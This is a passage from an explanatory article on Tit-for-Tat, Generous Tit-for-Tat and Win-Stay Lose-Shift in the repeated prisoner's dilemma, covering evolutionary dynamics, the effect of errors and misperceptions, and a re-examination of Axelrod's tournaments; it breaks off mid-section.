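# Tit-for-Tat, Generous Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift in the Evolution of Cooperation

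## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how strategies evolve in it

Tit-for-Tat, Generous Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift are strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players meet many times and each decides, at every meeting, whether to give something up to help the other. A player using Tit-for-Tat (TFT) copies the other player's last move. A player using Generous Tit-for-Tat (GTFT) does the same, but sometimes helps even after the other has refused to. A player using Win-Stay Lose-Shift (WSLS), also known as Pavlov, repeats a move if the result was good and changes it if the result was bad.

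Interest in these rules comes from a puzzle in evolutionary biology. Helping puts the helper at a disadvantage, so natural selection should eliminate it, yet people regularly cooperate with unrelated others. One standard explanation is direct reciprocity, in which individuals decide whether to help someone based on their earlier encounters with that same individual. TFT became its best-known example after winning the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, while GTFT and WSLS drew attention largely because they recover better from mistakes. Which of the three a population ends up with, and for how long, depends a good deal on the game and the population.

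### A single round

Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, trace the game to the 1950s, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher asked colleagues at the RAND Corporation to play several rounds of various two-player games. In one of these games, if both players maximised their own payoff, both ended up worse off than they needed to be. But the colleagues did not play that way, and they seemed to grow more cooperative over the rounds. John Nash replied that they had been playing a repeated game, which is different from a game played once.

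In each round, both players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Two cooperators each earn the reward R, and two defectors each earn the punishment P. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

Most authors add the condition 2R > T + S. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating in every round.

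The donation game is the simplest prisoner's dilemma, and most of the theory uses it. Cooperating costs the player c and gives the other player b, with b > c > 0. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, describes a version in which each player may pay one dollar for the other to receive three. So b = 3 and c = 1, and these will serve as the running example. The player who chooses the row earns:

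| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| Defect | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

The extra condition holds, since 2R = 4 and T + S = 2. It holds in every donation game, because T + S always equals R.

In a single round, a self-interested player should defect whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 0 and cooperating loses 1. Defecting is better by c in both cases. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and earn 0, although each would earn 2 if both cooperated.

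Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when neither player could earn more by switching alone. If both players defect, one who switches to cooperation loses 1 and gets nothing in return. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

### What repetition changes

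Repeating the game is not enough by itself to sustain cooperation. If both players know there will be exactly six rounds, both defect in the sixth, because nobody can retaliate afterward. The fifth round is then the last one that matters, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Economists call this backward induction. Sigmund reasonably treats it as a side issue, because people seldom know which of their meetings will be the last. He instead has an experimenter throw a die after each round and stop the game on a six.

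In the usual model, another round follows each one with continuation probability δ, so the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. The die is the case where δ is 5/6 and the average is six rounds.

Two TFT players cooperate in the first round and copy each other's previous move from then on, so each earns 2 per round, or 12 over the die game's average length of six rounds. If one of them switches to always defecting (ALLD), that player earns 3 in the first round and 0 in every later round, because the TFT player never cooperates again. The switch lowers the player's average total from 12 to 3.

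It is convenient to divide total payoffs by the average number of rounds. TFT and ALLD then earn the following per round, with the figures for δ = 0.9 in brackets:

| | Against TFT | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| TFT earns | R (2) | (1 − δ)S + δP (−0.1) |
| ALLD earns | (1 − δ)T + δP (0.3) | P (0) |

A TFT player's partner has no reason to switch to ALLD as long as R exceeds (1 − δ)T + δP, or equivalently δ > (T − R)/(T − P). In the donation game, this condition is δ > c/b, or δ > 1/3 in the example. The partner could instead defect once, accept the retaliation and then return to cooperating. That yields 3 and then −1 instead of 2 and 2, which is better only if 3 − δ > 2 + 2δ, or δ < 1/3. Hilbe and colleagues show that ruling out these two deviations is enough to rule out every other. TFT against TFT is therefore a Nash equilibrium in the example whenever the probability of another round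 exceeds one third.

Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, but so can many other outcomes. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain, as an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than they could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, these include practically any pair of average payoffs in which both players get at least P.

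The theorem permits full cooperation, permanent defection, and even a lopsided arrangement in which one player cooperates in every round and the other in only half of them, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5 respectively. Because it permits all of these, it can't be used to predict which one a population will reach. That prediction requires a list of strategies and an account of how they spread.

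### Strategies as lists of probabilities

A strategy for the repeated game can depend on all previous rounds. Theorists usually simplify the problem by studying memory-one strategies, in which a player considers only the last round. A round has four possible outcomes, CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move listed first. A memory-one strategy is therefore fully specified by its opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one after each outcome.

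If all four probabilities are 0 or 1, there are just 16 memory-one strategies. Remembering one more round raises the number to 65,536 (Nowak, 2026, *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*). The restriction to one round also has some experimental support. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, cite experiments in which simple rules that depend only on the last interaction describe most of what people do.

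In this notation TFT is (1, 0, 1, 0). The player cooperates after CC and DC, the two outcomes in which the other player cooperated, and defects after the other two. GTFT is (1, q, 1, q), where q > 0 is the probability of forgiving a defection. Both strategies are reactive, meaning that the player's own last move has no influence, so they can be described by just two numbers, the probability p of cooperating after the other player's C and the probability q of cooperating after a D. Always cooperating (ALLC) and ALLD are trivially reactive.

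WSLS is (1, 0, 0, 1), and it is not reactive. A WSLS player treats T and R as wins and P and S as losses. The player stays with C after CC (payoff R) and with D after DC (payoff T). After a loss the player shifts, from C to D after CD (payoff S) and from D to C after DD (payoff P), so mutual defection leads the player to cooperate in the next round.

All three rules start by cooperating. Here is how they fare against ALLD in the running example, with q set to one third for illustration. The averages are for a long game.

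| Strategy | Vector | First five moves against ALLD | Own average payoff | ALLD's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | (1, 0, 1, 0) | C D D D D | 0 | 0 |
| GTFT | (1, ⅓, 1, ⅓) | C, then C one time in three | −0.33 | 1 |
| WSLS | (1, 0, 0, 1) | C D C D C | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| ALLC | (1, 1, 1, 1) | C C C C C | −1 | 3 |
| ALLD | (0, 0, 0, 0) | D D D D D | 0 | 0 |

Against a defector, a TFT player loses 1 in the first round and nothing after that. A GTFT player still cooperates occasionally, though the defector never does. A WSLS player loses in the first round and shifts to D, then counts mutual defection as a loss too and shifts back to C, so the defector gets 3 every other round. Still, a defector earns less against any of the three than the 2 per round that two players of the same rule earn with each other, at least in a long game with this value of q.

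Against ALLC, all three rules start with C and keep cooperating, so both players earn 2 in every round. TFT, GTFT, WSLS and ALLC players behave identically when they play one another, unless someone defects by accident.

### Selection in a very large population

Baek and colleagues divide evolutionary models into two levels. The game level covers what each strategy earns against every other strategy, and the population level covers how those earnings determine which strategies spread.

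The second level can be read as genetic or cultural evolution. In genetic evolution, individuals inherit their strategy, and a higher payoff means more offspring. In cultural evolution, people imitate those who do well. Neither requires anyone to reason about the game, and much the same mathematics describes both. Selection of either kind can only act on existing strategies, so the models include mutation, which occasionally gives an individual a new strategy, often picked at random.

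The replicator equation is the standard tool for a very large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average, and shrinks when its payoff is below that average. The equation is deterministic, and without mutation a strategy that has died out cannot return.

Suppose that TFT competes with ALLD at δ = 0.9. If a share x of the population plays TFT, a TFT player earns on average 2x − 0.1(1 − x) and a defector earns 0.3x. The two are equal at x = 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent. TFT takes over if its share starts above this threshold and dies out if it starts below. Game theorists call the threshold an invasion barrier.

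A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, selection works against every rare mutant. The resident strategy must earn more against itself than the mutant earns against the resident. If these payoffs are equal, the resident must earn more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself.

At δ = 0.9, TFT and ALLD are each stable against the other. A rare TFT player among defectors earns −0.1 while the defectors earn 0, and a rare defector among TFT players earns 0.3 while the TFT players earn 2.

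TFT is no longer evolutionarily stable once ALLC is added to the strategies. TFT and ALLC players all earn 2 whichever of the two strategies they meet, so selection favors neither. ALLD has a similar weakness, since a player who defects in the first round and plays TFT afterwards behaves exactly like a defector in a population of defectors. Hilbe and colleagues note that such neutral mutants always exist in the repeated game unless players sometimes make mistakes.

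When two strategies are each stable against the other, the risk-dominant strategy is the one with the larger basin of attraction, meaning that it wins from more than half of all starting shares. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, show that this is the strategy with the larger sum of payoffs against itself and the other. At δ = 0.9, TFT has 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 and ALLD has 0.3 + 0 = 0.3, so TFT is risk-dominant.

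At δ = 0.4 the sums are 1.4 for TFT and 1.8 for ALLD. TFT against TFT is still a Nash equilibrium, since 0.4 exceeds one third, but ALLD is risk-dominant, and TFT grows only if it makes up more than three quarters of the population. In this example, TFT becomes risk-dominant when δ rises above 0.5.

### Chance in a finite population

Real populations are finite, so chance affects which strategies spread. A strategy may spread despite earning less than its rival, or die out while still rare despite earning more.

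The Moran process, from population genetics, is one way to model how strategies evolve. At each step, one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population, so the population size N stays constant. Fitness is a fixed background value plus w times the payoff from the game, where w is the intensity of selection. When w = 0, payoffs have no effect on fitness.

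The alternative is pairwise comparison, which suits imitation better. One individual, the focal player, compares payoffs with a randomly chosen role model and copies the role model's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_{\text{model}}-\pi_{\text{focal}})}}$$

where π is a payoff and β plays the part of w. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took this formula from statistical mechanics, where β would be the inverse of a temperature. At β = 0 the focal player tosses a coin. At β = 1 the focal player copies someone who earns 2 more with probability 0.88, and someone who earns 2 less with probability 0.12. As β grows very large, imitation of the more successful player becomes certain. When β is very small, the process reduces to the Moran process under weak selection.

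In either process, without further mutation, a mutant's strategy must eventually die out or take over. The probability that a single mutant's strategy takes over is its fixation probability. Traulsen and Hauert derive it in a few lines. Let γ<sub>j</sub> be the chance that the number of mutants falls from j to j − 1, divided by the chance that it rises from j to j + 1. Each additional mutant raises the probability of takeover by some amount, and the increase at each step equals the previous one multiplied by γ<sub>j</sub>. All the increases together must add up to 1, because with no mutants takeover is impossible and with N it has already happened. Hence

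$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\prod_{j=1}^{k}\gamma_j}$$

If mutants and residents always earn the same, every γ<sub>j</sub> is 1 and ρ is 1/N. Selection therefore favours a mutant's takeover when ρ is above 1/N and opposes it when ρ is below.

Hilbe and colleagues use a population of ten with the payoffs of the running example and δ = 0.9. A lone TFT player among nine defectors earns −0.1, slightly less than the defectors' average of 0.03. If chance produces a second TFT player, TFT players earn 0.13 and defectors average 0.07, and TFT's advantage grows quickly as more players adopt it. Under pairwise comparison with β = 1, the formula gives the lone TFT player a fixation probability of about 0.20, twice the neutral value of 0.1. For a lone defector among nine TFT players, the probability is about 0.0005.

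Finite populations therefore require a different definition of stability. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues call a resident strategy stable in a population of size N only if a single mutant has lower fitness than the residents and a fixation probability below 1/N. In the example, ALLD meets only the first condition.

TFT seems almost impossible to invade by comparison, but only while ALLD is its sole rival. An ALLC mutant in a population of TFT players earns the same payoff as they do, so its share changes only by chance, a process called neutral drift. In a population of ten, a single ALLC mutant takes over this way with probability 0.1. ALLC has no defence against defectors, so a single ALLD mutant then takes over with probability 0.74. ALLD is therefore much more likely to return after ALLC has replaced TFT than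 by invading TFT directly.

One can turn such numbers into a long-run forecast if mutations are so rare that each mutant's strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears. In this rare-mutation limit, the population nearly always consists of a single strategy, and the fixation formula gives the probabilities of switching from one to another. Baek and colleagues use this method to compute how often each strategy prevails. With only ALLD, TFT and ALLC available in the population of ten, and all mutations equally likely, the population consists of TFT players about 64 per cent of the time, ALLD players 28 per cent and ALLC players 8 per cent.

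Those percentages depend on the model's settings, so they don't support broad conclusions. When Baek and colleagues modelled 100 players with a one per cent error rate and the four deterministic reactive strategies (TFT, ALLC, ALLD and doing the opposite of the other player's last move), ALLD was the most common. The mutation rate can matter as much as these settings. In Nowak's simulations with memory-one strategies, payoffs stayed low in many donation games when a population of 100 had one mutation per 10,000 updates, while a population of 1,000 with one mutation per 100 updates reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tried.

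## How errors change what two strategies earn

When both players use the same strategy, pairs of TFT, GTFT and WSLS players differ only in how they play after someone defects by accident. Accidents are certain in a long game, so each pair's earnings depend on how quickly the two players return to cooperating.

### From one round to the next

When both players use memory-one strategies, the probability of each outcome in the next round depends only on the outcome of the current round. A random process with this property is called a Markov chain. Its states here are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the first player's move written first.

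Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the first player's probabilities of cooperating after these four outcomes, and p′₁ to p′₄ the second player's, with each player putting their own move first. The transition matrix has a row for each present outcome and a column for each next outcome, both in the order CC, CD, DC, DD:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix} p_1p'_1 & p_1(1-p'_1) & (1-p_1)p'_1 & (1-p_1)(1-p'_1)\\ p_2p'_3 & p_2(1-p'_3) & (1-p_2)p'_3 & (1-p_2)(1-p'_3)\\ p_3p'_2 & p_3(1-p'_2) & (1-p_3)p'_2 & (1-p_3)(1-p'_2)\\ p_4p'_4 & p_4(1-p'_4) & (1-p_4)p'_4 & (1-p_4)(1-p'_4)\end{pmatrix}$$

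The second and third rows pair p₂ with p′₃ and p₃ with p′₂ because the first player's CD is the second player's DC.

A player who intends to cooperate with probability x, but makes the opposite of the intended move with probability ε, cooperates with probability (1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x). With ε = 0.01, a cooperation probability of 1 becomes 0.99 and a probability of 0 becomes 0.01. If two TFT players have just cooperated, both cooperate again with probability 0.99², or 0.9801. Exactly one defects with probability 0.0198, and both defect with probability 0.0001.

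Let v be the list of long-run frequencies of the four outcomes. These frequencies must stay the same from one round to the next, so vM = v, and they must add up to 1. A distribution that satisfies both conditions is stationary. The first player's average payoff is then

$$\pi = R\,v_{CC}+S\,v_{CD}+T\,v_{DC}+P\,v_{DD}$$

and the first player's cooperation rate is v<sub>CC</sub> + v<sub>CD</sub>.

Without errors, there may be more than one stationary distribution. Two TFT players who both open with C cooperate forever, and two who both open with D defect forever. If one opens with C and the other with D, they take turns defecting. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, describe these repeating sequences as loops. The first moves decide which loop the players enter, and only errors let them leave it, after a time on the order of 1/ε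 rounds.

Errors also make every entry of the matrix positive, so any outcome can follow any other. If two copies of the same game start with different first moves, they will eventually have the same outcome in the same round, and from then on any given outcome has the same probability in both. The long-run frequencies therefore can't depend on how the game began, so there is only one stationary distribution. This is why Nowak kept every probability slightly away from 0 and 1 in the 2026 simulations.

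Forgetting the first move can take a while, though. For two TFT players its influence shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε per round, so at ε = 0.01 it halves about every 34 rounds. In a game that ends sooner, the opening still counts. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, give the formula for a continuation probability δ below 1:

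$$v=(1-\delta)\,v_0\,(I-\delta M)^{-1}$$

Here v₀ is the vector of probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, and I is the identity matrix. The formula averages over all rounds, weighting each by the chance that the game reaches it. At ε = 0.01, two TFT players who intend to open with C cooperate in about 92 per cent of their moves if the game lasts ten rounds on average, 66 per cent if it lasts a hundred and 52 per cent if it lasts a thousand. The results below are for the infinite game, where errors have their full effect.

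### A shortcut for reactive strategies

For reactive strategies, there is no need to solve for all four frequencies. As before, p and q are the first player's probabilities of cooperating after the other's C and D, and p′ and q′ are the second player's. Let x and y be their long-run cooperation rates. The first player faces a C a fraction y of the time and a D the rest of the time, so

$$x = py+q(1-y) = q+(p-q)y$$

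and likewise y = q′ + (p′ − q′)x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$x=\frac{q+(p-q)q'}{1-(p-q)(p'-q')}$$

*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) uses this formula for reactive strategies. In the donation game, the first player earns *by* − *cx*. The formula is undefined for two error-free TFT players because its denominator is zero. In that case, the players' first moves determine all their later moves.

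When both players use the same strategy, the formula reduces to q/(1 − p + q). For TFT at ε = 0.01, p is 0.99 and q is 0.01, so the players cooperate half the time. For GTFT with an intended q of one third, errors raise q to 0.337, and the players cooperate 97.1 per cent of the time.

One forgiving player is enough to prevent most of the damage from errors. If the same GTFT player meets a TFT player, the formula gives cooperation rates of 95.4 per cent for the GTFT player and 94.5 per cent for the TFT player.

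### One mistaken defection

The table below helps explain these numbers by following games in which the only mistake is the first player's accidental defection in round 2. GTFT forgives at random, so its row shows just one possible sequence of moves.

| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| GTFT | CC | DC | CD | DC | CC | CC |
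| WSLS | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC |

The second TFT player retaliates in round 3. The first player cooperates in that round, because the second player cooperated in round 2, but then answers the retaliation in round 4. The two continue this way, each punishing the other for the previous punishment.

Only another error can end this alternation, and at ε = 0.01 the next one takes about 50 rounds to occur. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by mistake, both players go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect until another error restarts the alternation.

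In the long run, each of the four outcomes occurs exactly a quarter of the time. Without an error, CC leads to CC, DD to DD, CD to DC and DC to CD, so each outcome has exactly one predecessor. Errors are equally likely in either direction. If all four outcomes are equally common in one round, they are therefore equally common in the next, and there is only one stationary distribution. Two TFT players each earn

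$$\frac{R+S+T+P}{4}$$

which is 1 in the running example, half of what they would earn without errors. The error rate does not appear in this expression. Making errors rarer doesn't help in an infinite game, because the disputes become less frequent but last correspondingly longer.

Two WSLS players recover from a mistaken defection in a fixed time. The player who defected by mistake has earned T and stays with D, while the other has earned S and shifts to D. Both then earn P, which counts as a loss, so both shift to C and cooperation resumes. The round of mutual defection lets them return together because both get the same bad result and react to it in the same way. This works only if the players move simultaneously.

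GTFT players recover from a mistaken defection after a random delay. The second player forgives the mistake with probability q and otherwise retaliates. If it retaliates, the first player forgives the retaliation with probability q, and so on. With q equal to one third, a third of mistakes draw no retaliation, but about one in 58 starts a run of more than ten defections.

### What an error costs

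To first order in ε, meaning that errors are rare enough for each dispute to end before the next error, one can compare the strategies by counting defections. A mistake in a WSLS pair leads to three defections in all: the mistaken one, and one by each player in the following round. In a GTFT pair, the expected number is

$$1+(1-q)+(1-q)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{q}$$

If two players each make mistakes at rate ε, they make 2ε mistakes per round on average. Each round has two moves, so if every mistake leads to k defections, the players defect in a fraction kε of their moves. WSLS players cooperate at a rate of about 1 − 3ε and GTFT players at about 1 − ε/q, and the two rates are equal when q = 1/3.

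The exact figures for ε = 0.01, in the running example, are close to this:

| Pair | Defections per error | Cooperation rate | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | no end until another error | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| GTFT, q = 1/10 | 10 | 91.5% | 1.83 |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 3 | 97.1% | 1.94 |
| GTFT, q = 1/2 | 2 | 98.0% | 1.96 |
| WSLS | 3 | 97.1% | 1.94 |
| ALLC | 1 | 99.0% | 1.98 |

The approximation is least accurate for q = 1/10, where it predicts 90 per cent, because disputes last long enough that a second error sometimes ends them early.

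Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) wrote in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* that GTFT players correct mistakes less efficiently than WSLS players. In the donation game, that is true only if q is below one third. More forgiving GTFT players recover better than WSLS players, and ALLC players lose least of all because they never retaliate. Resisting defectors also matters, however, and once q exceeds 1 − c/b, a defector among GTFT players earns more than they do.

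The threshold of one third also depends on the payoffs. In the donation game every defection costs the pair the same amount, b − c, so counting defections is enough. In other prisoner's dilemmas, a round in which both players defect may cost more or less than two rounds in which only one does. For general payoffs, WSLS and GTFT pairs do equally well when

$$q=\frac{2R-S-T}{4R-S-T-2P}$$

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, introduce the game with the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, the threshold falls to one fifth. Players who take turns defecting still average 2.5 each, while mutual defection gives them only 1, so WSLS players lose a relatively large amount of payoff while recovering from an error.

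A strategy that sustains cooperation without errors can lose it once errors occur. Baek and colleagues call a strategy a self-cooperator if two players using it cooperate almost always as the error rate ε approaches zero, and a self-defector if they almost never do. WSLS, or (1, 0, 0, 1), is a self-cooperator. Grim Trigger, (1, 0, 0, 0), differs in only one entry but is a self-defector. After one mistake, two Grim Trigger players defect until both cooperate by accident in the same round. At ε = 0.01, mutual cooperation breaks down about once in 50 rounds, and the players then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of restoring it each round. TFT is neither, since its cooperation rate stays at one half.

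### Payoffs between different strategies

The same method gives the payoffs for any pair. Imhof and colleagues worked them out for ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS, leaving out terms of order ε² and smaller. Each entry in the table is the row player's payoff against the column player.

| | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | R − ε(2R − S − T) | S + ε(R + P − 2S) | R − ε(3R − T − 2S) | (R + S)/2 + ε(T + P − R − S)/2 |
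| ALLD | T − ε(2T − R − P) | P + ε(S + T − 2P) | P + ε(S + 2T − 3P) | (P + T)/2 + ε(R + S − T − P)/2 |
| TFT | R + ε(2T + S − 3R) | P + ε(T + 2S − 3P) | (R + S + T + P)/4 | (R + S + T + P)/4 |
| WSLS | (R + T)/2 + ε(S + P − R − T)/2 | (P + S)/2 + ε(R + T − S − P)/2 | (R + S + T + P)/4 | R + ε(T + 2P + S − 4R) |

One can check the entries by tracing single mistakes. For example, when an ALLC player defects by accident against a TFT player, the TFT player earns S in that round and T in the next, when it retaliates. When the TFT player defects by accident, it earns T once, and the ALLC player doesn't retaliate. Without the mistakes, the TFT player would have earned R in each of these three rounds, so the change is 2T + S − 3R, which is the coefficient of ε in that entry.

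In the running example with ε = 0.01, the payoffs are as follows, with the long-run payoffs without errors in brackets:

| | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1.98 (2) | −0.96 (−1) | 1.95 (2) | 0.51 (2) |
| ALLD | 2.96 (3) | 0.02 (0) | 0.05 (0) | 1.49 (1.5) |
| TFT | 1.99 (2) | 0.01 (0) | 1.00 (2) | 1.00 (2) |
| WSLS | 2.47 (2) | −0.47 (−0.5) | 1.00 (2) | 1.94 (2) |

Errors barely change most entries. The large changes are in three pairings: TFT with TFT, TFT with WSLS, and WSLS with ALLC. In each, more than one loop is possible, and errors move the players from mutual cooperation into a loop that is worse for at least one of them.

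A WSLS player and an ALLC player cooperate until one of them makes a mistake. If the WSLS player defects by accident, it earns T, which counts as a win, so it keeps defecting. If the ALLC player defects by accident, the WSLS player earns S, shifts to D and then earns T. Either way, the WSLS player keeps defecting against a cooperator until the next mistake by either player restores mutual cooperation. They spend half the time in mutual cooperation and half with only the WSLS player defecting, so the WSLS player averages close to (R + T)/2.

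A WSLS player and a TFT player do badly together for a different reason. Any mistake during mutual cooperation puts them in a repeating loop of three outcomes, CD, DC and DD, with the WSLS player's move listed first. Only some mistakes get them out. At one of the three steps no single mistake can end the loop, and at each of the other two only a mistake by one particular player can. They therefore spend three quarters of their time in the loop and the rest in mutual cooperation.

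Errors also lead selection to favour an ALLC player among TFT players. In the table, the ALLC player earns 1.95, while the TFT players earn only 1 from one another. Without errors, ALLC could replace TFT only by neutral drift.

### Misread moves

All of this assumes errors of execution, in which a player makes the wrong move and both players see it. In an error of perception, a player makes the intended move but the other player misreads it. The two players then remember the last round differently.

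Boerlijst and colleagues trace such an error between two WSLS players. Both cooperate in round 2, but the first player believes the second defected.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player's move | C | C | D | D | C |
| Second player's move | C | C | C | D | C |
| Second player's move as the first player sees it | C | D | C | D | C |

The first player thinks round 2 was a loss and shifts to D in round 3. The game then continues as it would after an accidental defection in that round. The second player, who has been exploited, also shifts to D. Both then lose and return to C. A misread move therefore leads to three defections by a WSLS pair, the same number as an error of execution, but they start one round later.

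In a TFT pair, a player who misreads a C as a D retaliates, which starts the same endless dispute as before. GTFT players do somewhat better with misread moves than with mistaken ones. The player who misreads the C may forgive the supposed defection, so the expected number of defections is (1 − q)/q instead of 1/q. When q = 1/3, that is two defections, compared with three for WSLS. If all errors were misread moves, GTFT and WSLS would do equally well at q = 1/4.

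The type of error matters a great deal for some strategies. In Contrite Tit-for-Tat, which Boerlijst and colleagues also examine, players track each other's standing. A player who defects without provocation falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. Contrite players cooperate unless they are in good standing and the other player is not. After an accidental defection, the offender accepts one round of retaliation without defecting in return, so the mistake leads to only two defections, fewer than in a WSLS pair.

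But if a contrite player wrongly believes that the other has defected without cause, each comes to see their own defections as justified and the other's as unprovoked. They then take turns defecting, as TFT players do, for an average payoff of (T + S)/2. Yi and colleagues point out that when players remember only a fixed number of rounds, they forget a misread move after that many rounds and then both remember the same history. For WSLS players, this takes one round. Contrite players can keep disagreeing indefinitely, because each new standing depends on the previous one.

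Misread moves also weaken TFT as a defence. Without errors, a TFT player in a long game earns on average the same as the other player, whatever the other does. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) notes that this generally fails when players may observe moves incorrectly. If a TFT player misreads 1% of an ALLD player's defections as cooperation, the TFT player cooperates 1% of the time and averages −0.01 per round in the running example, while the defector averages 0.03.

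## Tit-for-Tat: why it can invade defectors but does not last

TFT became famous through two computer tournaments in which no player made a mistake. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) describes how he invited game theorists from five disciplines to submit programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted TFT, which was the simplest program and won. Axelrod then published the results and held a second tournament with more entries, and TFT won again.

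### The two tournaments

In the first tournament, 14 programs and one that moved at random each played every other program and a copy of itself for 200 rounds. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so two programs that always cooperated with each other scored 600 points each, and two that always defected scored 200 each. TFT won with an average of 504 points per match, ahead of the runner-up's 500.

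The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries, most of them from computer hobbyists. Some were attempts to improve on TFT. Axelrod kept the payoffs but no longer told entrants how long a match would last, so that nobody could plan to defect in the final round. Under the announced rule, each match had a 0.00346 chance of ending after any move, which gives a median length of 200 moves. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair. His report lists only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308) and gives an average of 151. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) infer from these figures in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* that the fifth was 156.

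Axelrod attributed TFT's success to five properties. It is nice, which means it is never the first to defect. It retaliates when provoked, forgives once the other player cooperates again, does not try to outscore the other player, and is simple enough for others to understand. TFT can never finish a match ahead, because it defects only after the other player has. It won because it drew high scores from most opponents while other programs lowered each other's scores.

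The result therefore depended on who else took part. The eight nice programs filled the top eight places in the first tournament and scored close to 600 against one another, so their order depended on their scores against the other programs, and largely on their scores against two that Axelrod called kingmakers. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, applied a two-stage format to the original scores, in which three groups of five each sent a winner to a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, TFT won 11 per cent of the tournaments and the original runner-up won 30 per cent. When only the eight nice programs played each other, TFT tied for last place.

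Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many opponents each outscored, which puts TFT last because it outscored none. This second criticism matters less for evolution because selection acts on payoffs. A player who narrowly beats everyone at a low score will have fewer imitators than one who ties at a high score.

### Running the old programs again

The code that ran the second tournament is lost, but the Fortran code of the strategies survives. Knight and colleagues got it to compile on modern machines with minimal changes and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Many entries made random choices, so the result of a single tournament depended partly on luck.

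TFT won about 63 per cent of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which Axelrod had ranked third, won about 31 per cent. Borufsen's program plays much like TFT, but it can break out of mutual defection and of the alternating defections that trap two TFT players after an error. Every 25 moves it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the opponent looks random or very uncooperative. TFT averaged 2.878 points per round and Borufsen's program averaged 2.861. TFT was therefore the most likely winner, but Borufsen's program might well have won Axelrod's tournament with other random numbers.

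Danny Champion's strategy, the original runner-up, fell to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found and corrected a bug in its surviving code, but they can't tell whether the bug affected the 1980 results.

The field was also friendly. Entrants had read about the first tournament, and many wrote programs meant to cooperate with TFT. Players cooperated in 75 per cent of all moves. When each move had a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, cooperation fell to 65 per cent and the rankings changed a great deal. Borufsen's program came tenth, and TFT finished behind it. Knight and colleagues admit that this test is somewhat unfair, since many entrants would have made their programs more forgiving had they known that errors would occur.

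Adding a few newcomers made less difference. The researchers tried adding every possible set of one, two, three or four entrants from a pool of 209 later strategies. TFT won about 85 per cent of the tournaments with one extra entrant, 72 per cent with two, 61 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four. It dropped to fourth place, by a small margin, when they added a group of strategies from a 2012 tournament. Two generous versions of TFT came first and third, and Borufsen's program came second.

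Among all 272 strategies, TFT did not rank in the top 16. Most of the leaders were programs that researchers had trained by computer, and they did well partly by exploiting weak opponents. Borufsen's strategy, the best of the original entries, ranked sixteenth.

The field in a tournament stays the same however badly some of its members do, so Axelrod also asked how a cooperative strategy gets a foothold among players who don't cooperate, and whether it can resist invasion once everyone uses it. TFT is good at getting a foothold but poor at resisting invasion.

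### Getting a foothold among defectors

Suppose that a share x of a very large population plays TFT and everyone else plays ALLD. In the donation game without errors, the average payoffs per round are

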